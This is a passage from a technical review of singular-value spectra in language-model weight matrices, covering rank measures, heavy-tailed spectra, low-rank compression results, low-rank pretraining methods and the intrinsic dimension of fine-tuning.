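The query matrices have a stable rank far below that of noise, and Staats and colleagues also found them far from random. The attention-output matrices are not close to random either, with a stable rank about a third of the noise value in both models. The value matrices are the nearest to noise. The attention-output result conflicts with that of Staats and colleagues, perhaps partly because of the measure. A single strong direction per matrix can lower the stable rank a great deal but would barely show in a histogram averaged over blocks, and Staats and colleagues did find that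 a few singular values of Pythia's attention-output matrices affect its predictions. Differences in the models' age, size and training recipe may also contribute. Whatever the cause, it isn't safe to assume that attention-output matrices stay random in transformers generally.

Stable rank also limits how good a low-rank approximation can be. The strongest direction's share of the energy is one divided by the stable rank, so r directions hold at most r divided by the stable rank. A Qwen query matrix is 896 by 896. At the average stable rank of 5.8 percent of that dimension, or about 52, the strongest direction holds about 2 percent of the energy. This is a small part of the matrix, though clearly more than the 0.4 percent or so expected from noise. Eight directions hold at most 15 percent, so a rank-8 approximation has an error of at least 92 percent of the matrix's Frobenius norm.

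For larger models, researchers have mainly measured the effective rank. Altaf gives 84 percent for Qwen3-0.6B and 86 percent for Qwen3-8B, so the percentage barely changed with a thirteenfold increase in size. Altaf also reports that Wu and colleagues found about 85 percent across Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models.

A high share of energy in the top singular directions can be weak evidence of low rank. *VeFA* (2025) reports that roughly the top two thirds of singular directions hold more than 99 percent of the energy in CLIP ViT-B/16 (an image model), RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 Medium, and describes the remaining directions as negligible. But in a large square random matrix, the top 77 percent of directions hold 99 percent of the energy, so the trained matrices are only slightly more concentrated than a random one.

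### Layers, model size and training time

Singular values tend to become more concentrated towards the output of a model, though not evenly. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eleven GPT-2-style models trained on different languages and kinds of text, including Russian, Japanese and poetry. The entropy used to compute the effective rank drops in the last few layers, most clearly in the attention-output and down-projection matrices, which write into the residual stream. The Frobenius norms of these matrices also rise almost linearly with depth. These trends are a second reason to doubt that attention-output matrices generally stay near their random initialization.

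*Understanding Transformers for Time Series* measures how the numerical rank of query matrices changes with model width in T5 language models and in Chronos, a family of time-series forecasting models. In T5 the rank grew almost in proportion to the width, so wider models were not lower in rank relative to their width. In Chronos the rank stayed low as the width grew. Training can evidently produce low-rank query matrices, and the paper again attributes the low rank in Chronos to the inputs, which span few directions.

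In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) followed the singular values of OLMo 2, a family of open language models, over much longer training. They trained the 1B model from scratch on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens, and also used released models of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters trained on 4 to 6 trillion tokens. They split each attention matrix by head. In the 1B model, each head's slice of the query matrix is 2048 by 128 and has at most 128 singular values, so these results are not directly comparable with those for whole query matrices.

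After 20 billion tokens, the heads' singular values formed a bulk with a tail of larger values. From 100 billion tokens onward, their spectra developed outliers and several narrow peaks, which neither the Marchenko-Pastur law nor a power law describes. At about the same point, the effective rank of some matrices fell well below that of the rest, and the matrix norms reached their maximum. The larger models had equally complicated spectra, and their spectral norms and stable ranks varied with relative depth in much the same way. The feed-forward matrices had simpler spectra throughout.

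Borodin and colleagues also tested which singular values the model relies on by randomly reassigning them among a matrix's singular directions. Reassigning all of them reduced the model's quality almost to zero, but reassigning only those in the bulk caused no significant loss. This is consistent with a nearly random bulk, though the test kept the bulk directions and only shuffled their singular values.

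Continued pretraining on a new subject hardly changes the singular values. After a model had been trained further on mathematics, Borodin and colleagues restored its earlier singular values but kept the new singular vectors. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not change. The model's new learning was therefore in the singular vectors, and no rank measure can detect changes in those. The researchers note that all these results come from one model family and one optimiser.

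### Heavy tails: an older account of the same spectra

Between 2019 and 2021, Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed an influential account of these spectra called heavy-tailed self-regularisation. In pretrained networks, many of them image classifiers, they found that the squared singular values of well-trained layers often have a long upper tail that follows a power law. The density of squared singular values λ in the tail is proportional to λ^(−α), so a smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. They interpreted the tail as a sign that training regularises a network without an explicit penalty. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes the theory's practical promise as predicting trends in model quality without any training or test data.

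*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes the usual interpretation of the exponent α, in which a layer is considered well trained if α is between 2 and 4, over-fitted if it is below 2, and nearly random if it is above 4.

A power-law tail is a different property from low rank. Suppose all the squared singular values of a large matrix followed a power law with exponent α, above some smallest value. For α above 2, the top fraction f of directions would hold a share of the energy equal to

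f^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

If the squared singular values follow a power law whose density has exponent α = 3, the top fraction f of directions holds √f of the energy, so 90 percent of the energy takes 81 percent of the directions. A random square matrix needs only 51 percent. Low rank in this sense appears only as α approaches 2. At α = 2.1, 90 percent of the energy takes 31 percent of the directions. In real matrices only the tail follows the power law, so the exponent determines even less about how concentrated the energy is. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) notes that a fitted exponent does not uniquely determine how concentrated a finite matrix is.

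Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, give the theory its broadest recent use, with up to 499 open models of 19 million to 70 billion parameters. They estimate an exponent for each matrix from the larger half of its squared singular values, λ1 to λk:

α = 1 + k / (ln(λ1/λ(k+1)) + ... + ln(λk/λ(k+1)))

The exponents for all seven matrix types in every layer make up the model's signature. At the start of training, the exponents are high and uniform across layers. They then fall in every layer and begin to vary with depth, dropping across the early layers, staying flat in the middle, dipping further on and rising in the last layers. This profile changes little after step 16,000, and fine-tuning barely affects it. Llama-3.1 and Tulu-3, which was fine-tuned from it, both have an exponent of about 2.85.

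Profiles also differ between model families, and feed-forward matrices separate independently trained models better than attention matrices do. By matching signatures, Zhang and colleagues assigned 98.4 percent of 128 fine-tuned models to the correct base model out of eight. The profiles of unrelated models are still correlated, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.92 between Llama-2-7b and six other base models.

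Their exponent is hard to compare directly with the range of 2 to 4, because that range comes from a different procedure, which fits only the extreme tail. For a large random square matrix the formula gives about 2.1, which would count as well trained by that range. Zhang and colleagues also reverse the usual reading, describing layers with larger exponents as over-trained and layers with smaller ones as under-trained. But their own training curves start high and fall, which suits the usual reading better.

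Zhang and colleagues also used the signatures to predict benchmark scores, with an average error of about 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Their method averages the scores of the three models with the most similar signatures. Much of its accuracy could therefore come from matching related models, since models fine-tuned from the same base tend to have similar scores. However, the researchers report that the predictions ranked models correctly within two Llama families more often than chance on seven of eight tests. But adding noise as large as the weights left Llama-2-7b's signature 97 percent similar to the original, while Altaf found that random changes with an eighth of the norm of Qwen3-0.6B's weights cut its GSM8K accuracy from 59.5 percent to about 5. The method would therefore probably predict the same score for a badly damaged copy as for the intact model.

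Other tests of the theory have gone against it. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares ordinary transformers with a variant that replaces LayerNorm, which rescales activations, with a function that bounds them. At the largest scale, 92.2 percent of the variant's layers had power-law spectra by the paper's criterion, compared with 63.6 percent of the ordinary model's. But the variant's validation loss was 27.9 percent higher. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) compares power-law fits with exponential fits, the minimal check for a heavy tail, and finds the power law significantly better for only some matrices.

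Borodin and colleagues found that the power-law fit to OLMo 2's feed-forward matrices worsened during training while the model improved. They conclude that a power-law tail is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. They also found that ranking attention heads by the quality of the fit was little better than random at identifying which heads mattered for learning mathematics.

The argument is still going on. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) and *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) appeared within weeks of each other. The second identifies the problem as the metrics' lack of invariance under changes to the weights that preserve what the network computes.

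That problem affects rank measures too, as an attention head shows. In the original transformer, a head's query matrix A and key matrix B matter only through their product ABᵀ, so for any invertible M, replacing A with AM and B with B(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves every attention score unchanged. If A has full column rank, some choice of M makes all the singular values of AM equal. The same head can therefore have a query matrix whose singular values are strongly concentrated or all equal. Rescaling and reordering, the two changes that Zhang and colleagues tested, do not affect the exponent, but a general M does. The singular values of a query matrix alone thus partly reflect how training happened to split the product into two factors, an ambiguity that the singular values of the combined key-query matrix do not have.

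### "Approximately low-rank" and "near full-rank"

Researchers currently describe pretrained weight matrices both as approximately low rank and as nearly full rank, sometimes for the same kinds of model. Borodin and colleagues write in their background section that weight matrices are "often approximately low rank". Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SMoA*, argue that pretrained weights are long-tailed and "numerically near full-rank", and give this as a reason to replace LoRA with a method whose updates can reach a higher rank.

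The main evidence for the low-rank description is stable rank, which is 17.8 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B against 43.6 percent for noise, and plots in which a few singular values stand far above the bulk. This evidence shows that the leading directions are much stronger than chance would produce, but not that the remaining directions are small in total. In Qwen's query matrices, the top eight directions hold at most 15 percent of the energy.

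The near-full-rank description comes mainly from counting singular values above some small cut-off. The threshold count is 97.6 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which rules out exact low rank. But it is 99.6 percent for noise, so a high count cannot show that the many small directions carry information.

Liu and colleagues therefore need other evidence that they do, and rely on the analysis by Staats and colleagues and on similar plots for layers 5, 15 and 25 of Llama-2-7B. Their argument uses the word "tail" in two senses. In a histogram of singular values, the heavy tail consists of the large values beyond the edge of the bulk, which is where they find singular vectors aligned with the activations. In their argument against LoRA, the tail is everything after the r largest singular values. The two overlap only if a matrix has more than r large outliers. That is plausible for r = 32, since they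 report that a substantial fraction of the singular values lies beyond the bulk, but it would show only that more than 32 singular values are large, which is little evidence about the smallest ones. The small outliers that Staats and colleagues found, and their experiments on removing singular values, are better evidence about those.

The effective rank is a reasonable compromise between the two kinds of measure. In the 257-million-parameter model in *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026), it predicted how far the matrices could be reduced in rank without loss, which the paper argues stable rank cannot do. That model was trained with a penalty that lowers the effective rank, so this relationship may not hold in ordinary models. If it did, an effective rank of 85 percent would leave no room for savings in a square matrix.

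## What is lost when a model is cut to low rank

Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each direction, but not whether the model needs that direction. The direct test is to remove some directions and run the model. If pretrained weights were low-rank in a practically important sense, removing the directions with small singular values would barely reduce the model's performance.

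### Plain truncation

Plain truncation replaces each weight matrix with its best rank-r approximation, stored as two thin factors. Papers usually describe the cut by the share of parameters kept. For a square matrix, the two factors have fewer parameters than the original only when r is below half of full rank, so keeping 80 percent of the parameters of a 4096 by 4096 matrix means cutting it to rank 1638, or 40 percent of full rank.

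The usual measure of damage is perplexity, the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a perplexity of 6 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

Harder, Becking and colleagues (2026), in *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)*, truncated LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model. Plain truncation to 80 percent of the parameters raised its perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 5.68 to 19,438, and truncation to 60 percent raised it to 52,839. A model that gave every token in LLaMA-7B's 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability would have scored 32,000. With 80 percent of the parameters kept, average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests fell from 57 to 32.8 percent, about what guessing would give.

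Yet the milder cut probably removed less than a fifth of the energy of a typical square matrix. The top 40 percent of directions hold about 81 percent of the energy even in a random square matrix, and trained matrices tend to be more concentrated. A small error in the weights evidently does not guarantee a small error in the model.

### Weighting the error by the inputs

A layer computes Wx, so an approximation Ŵ produces the output error (W − Ŵ)x, which depends on the inputs x. Suppose W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and that the first entry of x is always ±0.1 and the second always ±1. The two outputs are then ±0.2 and ±1. Plain truncation to rank one keeps the 2 and drops the 1, which discards 96 percent of the output's energy, while dropping the 2 would have discarded 4 percent.

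Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, correct for this. Their method runs a small calibration text through the model and collects a layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X. The quantity to minimise is then the output error ‖(W − Ŵ)X‖ in the Frobenius norm. This norm depends on X only through XXᵀ, so X can be replaced by any square matrix C with CCᵀ = XXᵀ:

‖(W − Ŵ)X‖ = ‖(W − Ŵ)C‖

By the Eckart-Young theorem, the best rank-r approximation of W comes from truncating WC, rather than W, to rank r and then multiplying by C⁻¹. Each dropped singular value of WC adds exactly its square to the output error on the calibration text.

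Harder and colleagues compared this method with plain truncation and with ASVD, an earlier method that only rescales the weights using statistics of each input channel. Their own method, AIR, starts from the SVD-LLM solution and adjusts the factors so that errors count more in weights that strongly influence the model's predictions. The table gives perplexities for LLaMA-7B on WikiText-2, without retraining after the cut.

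| Parameters kept | Plain truncation | ASVD | SVD-LLM | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19,438 | 116 | 7.87 | 7.51 |
| 60% | 52,839 | 4,915 | 13.81 | 11.27 |
| 40% | 105,082 | 143,631 | 63.83 | 42.52 |
| 20% | 196,320 | 24,959 | 854 | 472 |

Weighting by the inputs improves the truncation enormously, but the improvement is evidence about activations more than about weights. If U holds the top r left singular vectors of WC, the truncated matrix is U Uᵀ W C, and multiplying by C⁻¹ leaves U Uᵀ W. The columns of U are the strongest directions in the layer's outputs, so this replacement relies on low-rank activations, not low-rank weights. Yu and Wu used the same replacement for their image classifier, apart from the treatment of the mean.

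The loss also depends on the text. SVD-LLM was calibrated on WikiText-2. On C4, a collection of web pages, it raised the perplexity from 7.34 to 16.65 with 80 percent of the parameters kept, and to 56.33 with 60 percent kept. A matrix that was itself close to low-rank would lose little on any text that gave it inputs of ordinary size.

### Recent models

Later methods also take account of how errors affect the model's predictions. Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, start from a second-order approximation to the rise in the loss, which they simplify to

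‖G^(1/2) (W − Ŵ) A^(1/2)‖²

Here A is the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs, and G is the average of ggᵀ over the gradients g of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. An error counts for more if the inputs often have a large component along its direction and if the loss is sensitive to the resulting change in the output. Setting G to the identity matrix gives the SVD-LLM objective. With 70 percent of the parameters kept in every matrix, including G lowered the perplexity of the compressed Llama 3-8B from 34.64 to 16.23, while the original model's perplexity was 6.14.

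Some methods also choose how far to cut each matrix. *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) gives each matrix its own compression ratio, and *Dobi-SVD* (2025) learns the cut-offs by gradient descent. Thoma and colleagues predict the damage from each possible rank of each matrix, then use a solver to choose the ranks that minimise the total predicted damage within the parameter budget.

Their tests on Llama 3-8B show that lost energy predicts damage poorly, even after weighting. With 60 percent of the parameters kept, using the same ratio everywhere gave a perplexity of 33.97, while choosing ranks by lost energy alone gave 65.70. They then rescaled each matrix's predicted damage by how much the model's predictions changed when they cut only that matrix. This lowered the perplexity to 27.56, and a further penalty on cutting early blocks lowered it to 16.08. According to *AA-SVD* (2026),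 early blocks need protection partly because compressing them shifts the inputs that later layers receive.

The next table gives Thoma and colleagues' results with these refinements. Each cell has the perplexity on WikiText-2, then the average accuracy in percent on six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 33.

| Parameters kept | Mistral-7B | Llama 3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
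| 100% | 5.25 / 64.0 | 6.14 / 63.3 | 9.71 / 62.0 |
| 90% | 5.35 / 62.7 | 6.51 / 61.8 | 9.81 / 62.6 |
| 80% | 5.92 / 57.6 | 8.04 / 56.8 | 10.28 / 59.0 |
| 70% | 7.28 / 51.7 | 10.71 / 49.9 | 11.67 / 53.3 |
| 60% | 10.32 / 43.8 | 16.08 / 44.2 | 15.07 / 45.6 |

Removing a tenth of the parameters does almost no harm, but Llama 3-8B loses almost two thirds of its margin over random guessing when 40 percent are removed, even after considerable effort to choose the right directions. Fine-tuning the compressed model can recover some of the lost performance. Harder and colleagues used it to reduce LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 11.27 to 9.09 at 60 percent compression.

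Newer models may be harder to compress. Harder and colleagues used SVD-LLM to compress three models to 60 percent of their parameters, and measured perplexities of 13.81 for LLaMA-7B, 16.65 for LLaMA 2-7B and 230 for Llama 3-8B. Meta trained Llama 3 on far more text than the first LLaMA, so it may use more of the directions in its weight matrices, but other differences between the models could also explain the gap. Larger models seem easier to compress, since the perplexity of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA rose only from 4.11 to 7.74.

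Other kinds of compression do less harm, so the weights contain redundancy that is not low-rank. In *Large Language Model Compression with Global Rank and Sparsity Optimization*, Zhou, Qiao and colleagues (2025) deleted half of the individual entries of Llama 3-8B with an existing method, SparseGPT, and perplexity rose from 8.56 to 11.95. Their own method, which keeps a low-rank part plus some individual entries, reached 10.35 at the same budget. They argue that low rank alone may not suffice when the singular values fall off slowly. The two groups' test set-ups differ, and these counts ignore the space needed to store the positions of the surviving entries. Still, deleting half the entries raised perplexity by 40 percent, while a low-rank cut that keeps 60 percent raised it by 162 percent. Lowering the precision does even less harm. Storing the compressed LLaMA-7B in 4 bits per number instead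 of 16 raised its perplexity only from 11.27 to 11.99, according to Harder and colleagues.

### Removing one part of the spectrum at a time

Truncation removes all the weak directions together, so it does not show which of them mattered. Staats and colleagues divided the singular values of each matrix in Pythia into deciles by size. They set one decile to zero in every matrix of one type, such as the query matrices, and measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books.

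Removing the largest decile of singular values did the most damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, the damage shrank gradually towards the small singular values. In the attention-output matrices, only a few singular values had much effect. But in the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest decile hurt the model more than removing a decile from the middle.

Direction i contributes si (vi·x) ui to the output, so a small si can still matter if the inputs are large along vi. This is consistent with the overlap Staats and colleagues found between activations and the smallest singular directions of feed-forward matrices. The shape of these matrices also helps explain why their smallest directions matter. In a random matrix four times as wide as it is tall, the smallest decile of singular values holds about 3 percent of the energy, compared with less than 0.1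 percent in a square one. Size alone cannot explain their importance, because the middle deciles hold more energy and matter less.

A bulk of singular values that matches the Marchenko-Pastur law, and so looks like noise, may contain nothing learned and yet be necessary. Staats and colleagues tested the effect of removing such values from small image classifiers, in one case freezing the first two layers at their random starting values and training only the later ones. The frozen network reached 46 percent accuracy, compared with 53.5 percent for a fully trained network. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of both networks until 80 percent of the sum was gone. The fully trained network kept about 50 percent accuracy, but the frozen one fell to guessing because its later layers had learned to rely on details of the random matrices.

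### Small singular values before and after fine-tuning

Earlier work seemed to disagree about small singular values. Hsu and colleagues (2022) found them important in language models. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) found that removing them from selected matrices often improved a model's performance without further training. Sharma and colleagues named this procedure LASER, for layer-selective rank reduction.

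Staats and colleagues tested whether the order of fine-tuning and compression explained the difference. They used BERT and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When they removed the smallest decile of singular values from all matrices except the embeddings and then fine-tuned the model, its accuracy stayed within the variation between five random seeds. When they fine-tuned first and then removed the same decile, accuracy dropped sharply. Removing the largest decile hurt accuracy in either order. These results fit the findings of both Hsu and colleagues, who fine-tuned before compressing, and Sharma and colleagues, who did not fine-tune at all.

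Staats and colleagues conclude that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning stores what it learns there. But their result could also arise because fine-tuning can repair the damage only if the removal comes first. Their Pythia results call for caution, because the smallest tenth of the singular values in Pythia's feed-forward matrices mattered even though the model had not been fine-tuned. The order of removal and fine-tuning does reconcile the two earlier papers, but it does not establish that small singular values are unimportant in a pretrained model. LASER does not show this either, because it removes components only from chosen layers.

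Staats and colleagues also warn against pruning aligned models, which have been further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If alignment relies on small singular values, as fine-tuning on BoolQ seems to, truncation could remove it while leaving general ability intact. They cite evidence that alignment can lower scores on some tasks, which might be why removing small singular values sometimes raises them. They did not test an aligned model, so this remains a hypothesis. If truncation does remove alignment, a perplexity score would be unlikely to show it.

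### Removing the strongest directions

Perplexity can also fail to reflect damage to reasoning. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* reports the opposite of truncation, removing the top 1 percent of singular directions in selected layers, which means two directions for an attention head of rank 128. The controls were edits with the same spectrum in random directions. Removing the learned directions did more damage than the average control in all 20 combinations of four models and five reasoning benchmarks, and the difference was statistically significant in 18.

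In nine layers of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top directions of the query and key matrices alone lowered accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 57.8 to 32.7 percent, but raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.10. Removing random directions as a control lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. A compressed model may therefore lose much of its accuracy on a task even when its perplexity barely changes, so the accuracy figures in compression papers are worth reading too.

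These results confirm that the outliers at the top of the spectrum are important, but not that the other 99 percent of directions are dispensable. The paper also reports a small gain from deleting the weakest directions, but only when the researchers scaled up the remaining ones to compensate, and they do not count the gain as a benefit of the deletion.

### Training at low rank from the start

A network can instead have low-rank weights throughout training, if each matrix is a product of two thin factors and the optimiser adjusts only those. *SLTrain* (2024) compares this with truncation. A LLaMA-style model with 60 million parameters and vectors of 512 entries reached a perplexity of 34.06 after ordinary training. Truncating its weight matrices to rank 128 raised this to 36,633. A model trained from scratch with factors of rank 128 reached 78.18, which is much worse than the ordinary model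 but far better than the truncated one.

The truncated matrices were still useful. Keeping them fixed and training a correction to a random 3 percent of the entries lowered the perplexity from 36,633 to 51.98. SLTrain builds on this by training low-rank factors and a random 3 percent of entries together from the start, and reached 34.15. But the sum of a low-rank matrix and such a sparse one almost always has full rank, so these results do not show that low-rank weights are enough.

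Most methods described as "low-rank pretraining" are similar in this respect. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with ordinary training at three model sizes. The perplexities below are on held-out web text.

| Method | What has low rank | 60M | 130M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 34.12 | 25.09 | 19.43 |
| GaLore | The gradient that the optimiser uses | 34.91 | 25.62 | 19.87 |
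| Fira | The optimiser's running averages | 31.13 | 23.18 | 17.40 |
| CoLA | Two thin matrices with a nonlinear function between them | 33.47 | 25.79 | 19.58 |
| SLTrain | One of the two parts of each weight matrix | 35.71 | 26.48 | 20.64 |
| ReLoRA | Each of a series of updates | 42.76 | 35.88 | 29.99 |

GaLore, Fira and ReLoRA all store full-sized weight matrices that can reach any rank. CoLA does have a narrow bottleneck, but no single low-rank matrix could replace its two matrices because there is a nonlinear function between them. Fira's lead over ordinary training is therefore a result about optimisers. The study also found that, at 350 million parameters, ordinary training produced weights with a higher effective rank and stable rank than any of the five methods did.

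Shivagunde and colleagues also averaged the weights of pairs of models in varying proportions. The loss rose by about 2 to 8 along the straight line between any two methods' solutions, and this barrier grew during training. They conclude that the methods reach separate regions of weight space. But two ordinary runs from different random starts often have a barrier between them too. They ran each method only once at each size, so there is no baseline for how much of the barrier comes from the rank constraint.

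Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, went further and factorised every matrix except the embeddings, at a quarter of full rank, with no full-sized weights in the background. Such training is often unstable. If W = ABᵀ, an update to both factors changes W by

ΔW = ΔA Bᵀ + A ΔBᵀ + ΔA ΔBᵀ

so the same step in the factors produces a larger step in W as the factors grow. Nothing in the loss prevents one factor from growing while the other shrinks, because doubling A and halving B leaves W the same. With a standard optimiser, the spectral norm of ΔW was 10 to 30 times larger than in ordinary training. Their method, Spectron, makes all the singular values of each factor's update equal and sets their size to η/(‖A‖ + ‖B‖ + 1), where η is the learning rate and the norms are spectral. This keeps the spectral norm of ΔW at or below η.

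With this change, a factorised model of 454 million parameters matched the validation loss of an ordinary model of 780 million with the same amount of training computation. The factorised model needs less arithmetic per token, so it can train for longer with the same computation. The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters. Low-rank training still took more hours because the software for it is less optimised.

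Results like these show that a transformer can predict text well without full-rank matrices, but not whether ordinary training produces matrices that are close to low-rank. The SLTrain comparison suggests that it does not, at least in a small model. Training with a rank limit of 128 from the start was workable, but cutting the matrices to rank 128 after ordinary training ruined the model. Models trained with a nuclear-norm penalty tolerate the cut better, but ordinary pretraining doesn't include that penalty. When rank is limited throughout training, each layer learns to work with the output of the other limited layers, whereas truncation changes all the layers at once after training has ended, so they can't adapt to one another.

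## The intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning

Cutting a trained model's weight matrices to low rank usually does serious damage, but Sheen and colleagues also cite another kind of evidence for the claim that pretrained weights are low-rank. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that a language model with hundreds of millions of weights can learn some new tasks almost as well when training adjusts only a few hundred numbers. Whether this is evidence about the rank of the weights depends on what those numbers are.

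### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the method for networks that start from random weights. Write all D parameters of a model as one long vector θ. Ordinary training can move θ in any direction, but Li and colleagues allow only

θ = θ₀ + P z

Here θ₀ is the starting point, which for fine-tuning is the pretrained weights, and P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, each column of length one. Training changes only z, a vector of d numbers that starts at zero. The model still uses all D parameters, but training can reach only a d-dimensional slice of their possible settings. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which this restricted training reaches 90 percent of the performance of ordinary training. Researchers find it by repeating the training with different values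 of d.

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a problem that has 1000 parameters and ten requirements. The first hundred parameters must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. From any solution, the parameters can move in 990 independent directions without breaking a requirement, so the intrinsic dimension is 1000 − 990 = 10. Random subspaces began to contain solutions at dimension d = 10, as expected.

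Real networks rarely have such clean solutions, so the definition has a threshold. Li and colleagues first tried to match full performance, but the measured dimension varied widely and could come close to D. With the 90 percent threshold, a network of 199,210 parameters that classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) had an intrinsic dimension of about 750. Across 20 such networks, the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33.

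### Making the projection affordable

P becomes enormous for a language model. RoBERTa-Large, from 2019, has about 355 million parameters, so at d = 1000 the matrix has 355 billion entries and takes 1.42 terabytes at four bytes each. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore used the Fastfood transform, as Li and colleagues had done for their larger networks. It replaces a dense random matrix with a product of simple ones:

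M = H G Π H B

B flips the signs of randomly chosen entries, Π shuffles the entries, and G multiplies each entry by a random normal number. H is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular. Multiplying by H mixes every input entry into every output entry, and a fast algorithm does this with about d log₂ d additions, without storing H. The product of these matrices behaves much like a dense matrix of random normal numbers.

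P is a stack of about D/d independent copies of M, each d by d, with d rounded up to a power of two. At d = 1000, multiplying by P takes about 20 additions per model parameter instead of 1000 multiplications, and the storage falls to a few gigabytes.

A random direction in parameter space spreads its change over all layers in proportion to their size, although some layers may matter more for a given task. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore also tested a layer-aware variant:

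θᵢ = θ₀ᵢ + λᵢ (P z)ᵢ

where i is the layer and λᵢ is a trained scale for it. In a model with m layers, z has d − m entries, so the number of trained parameters is still d.

### The founding measurements

Aghajanyan and colleagues measured four models on two tasks. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, the model must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. In QQP, which has about 363,000, it must do the same for two questions. For each model and task, they ran 100 trainings with d between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates each time. They also projected the classification head, the new layer that outputs the answer, so that d accounts for everything training changes.

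| Model | MRPC, layer-aware | MRPC, plain | QQP, layer-aware | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large needed only 207 trained parameters for MRPC, fewer than one for every million in the full model. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained with a better procedure, so its lower intrinsic dimensions suggest that intrinsic dimension depends heavily on pretraining.

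To test this, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily for all six, even though the target, 90 percent of each checkpoint's own full fine-tuning accuracy, rose as pretraining continued. Harder tasks, such as inference questions that people wrote to fool language models, had higher intrinsic dimensions throughout.

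Aghajanyan and colleagues describe pretraining as implicitly minimising intrinsic dimension. This wording resembles the claim that training implicitly minimises the nuclear norm, but they report no singular values.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also compared existing models of many sizes from eight families, including T5 and XLNet, and found that larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions on MRPC. These models also differ in their training data and methods. The researchers would have preferred to train models of many sizes the same way, but lacked the resources.

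### A bound on generalisation

Aghajanyan and colleagues also used intrinsic dimension to explain why a huge model can learn from a few thousand examples without merely memorising them. Given the pretrained weights and the random seed for P, the d trained numbers fully describe the fine-tuned model. If each number can take r values, there are r^d possible models. For any one of them, the chance that its error rate on m random examples is more than t below its true error rate is at most exp(−2mt²). Multiplying this by r^d bounds the chance that any of the models is off by that much, and the bound becomes small once t exceeds roughly

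√(d ln r / (2m))

The bound on the gap between training error and true error therefore grows like √(d/m) and doesn't depend on the total number of parameters. With 16-bit numbers, the bound for RoBERTa-Large is about 11 percentage points on QQP but about 56 on MRPC, which is too loose to be useful. The bound also covers only models trained inside the random subspace, and Aghajanyan and colleagues note that nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays in such a subspace.

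### Reasoning tasks: millions of parameters

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured intrinsic dimension with newer models and a harder task. They fine-tuned the 1-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-3, Google's open language model, on the GSM8K mathematics problems. They kept the problems the same but varied the solutions in the training data across 14 styles, from a bare answer to a short executable program.

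Random projections are hard to train in models of this size, so Prasad and colleagues used LoRA instead. They tried 20 settings for the smaller model and 30 for the larger, from rank 1 on the query and value matrices to full rank on all attention and feed-forward matrices. They defined the intrinsic dimension of a style as the smallest number of LoRA parameters that reached a fixed training accuracy (63 percent for the 4B model). The table gives some results for that model. Test accuracy is the geometric mean over six sets of problems.

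| Style of worked solution | Intrinsic dimension (millions) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 | 7.2 |
| Brief equations | 533 | 22.1 |
| One or two sentences | 3.9 | 32.6 |
| Critical-thinking format | 104 | 37.5 |
| Unrestricted reasoning by a larger Gemma model | 2.05 | 42.0 |
| Program that a computer runs | 1.49 | 46.2 |

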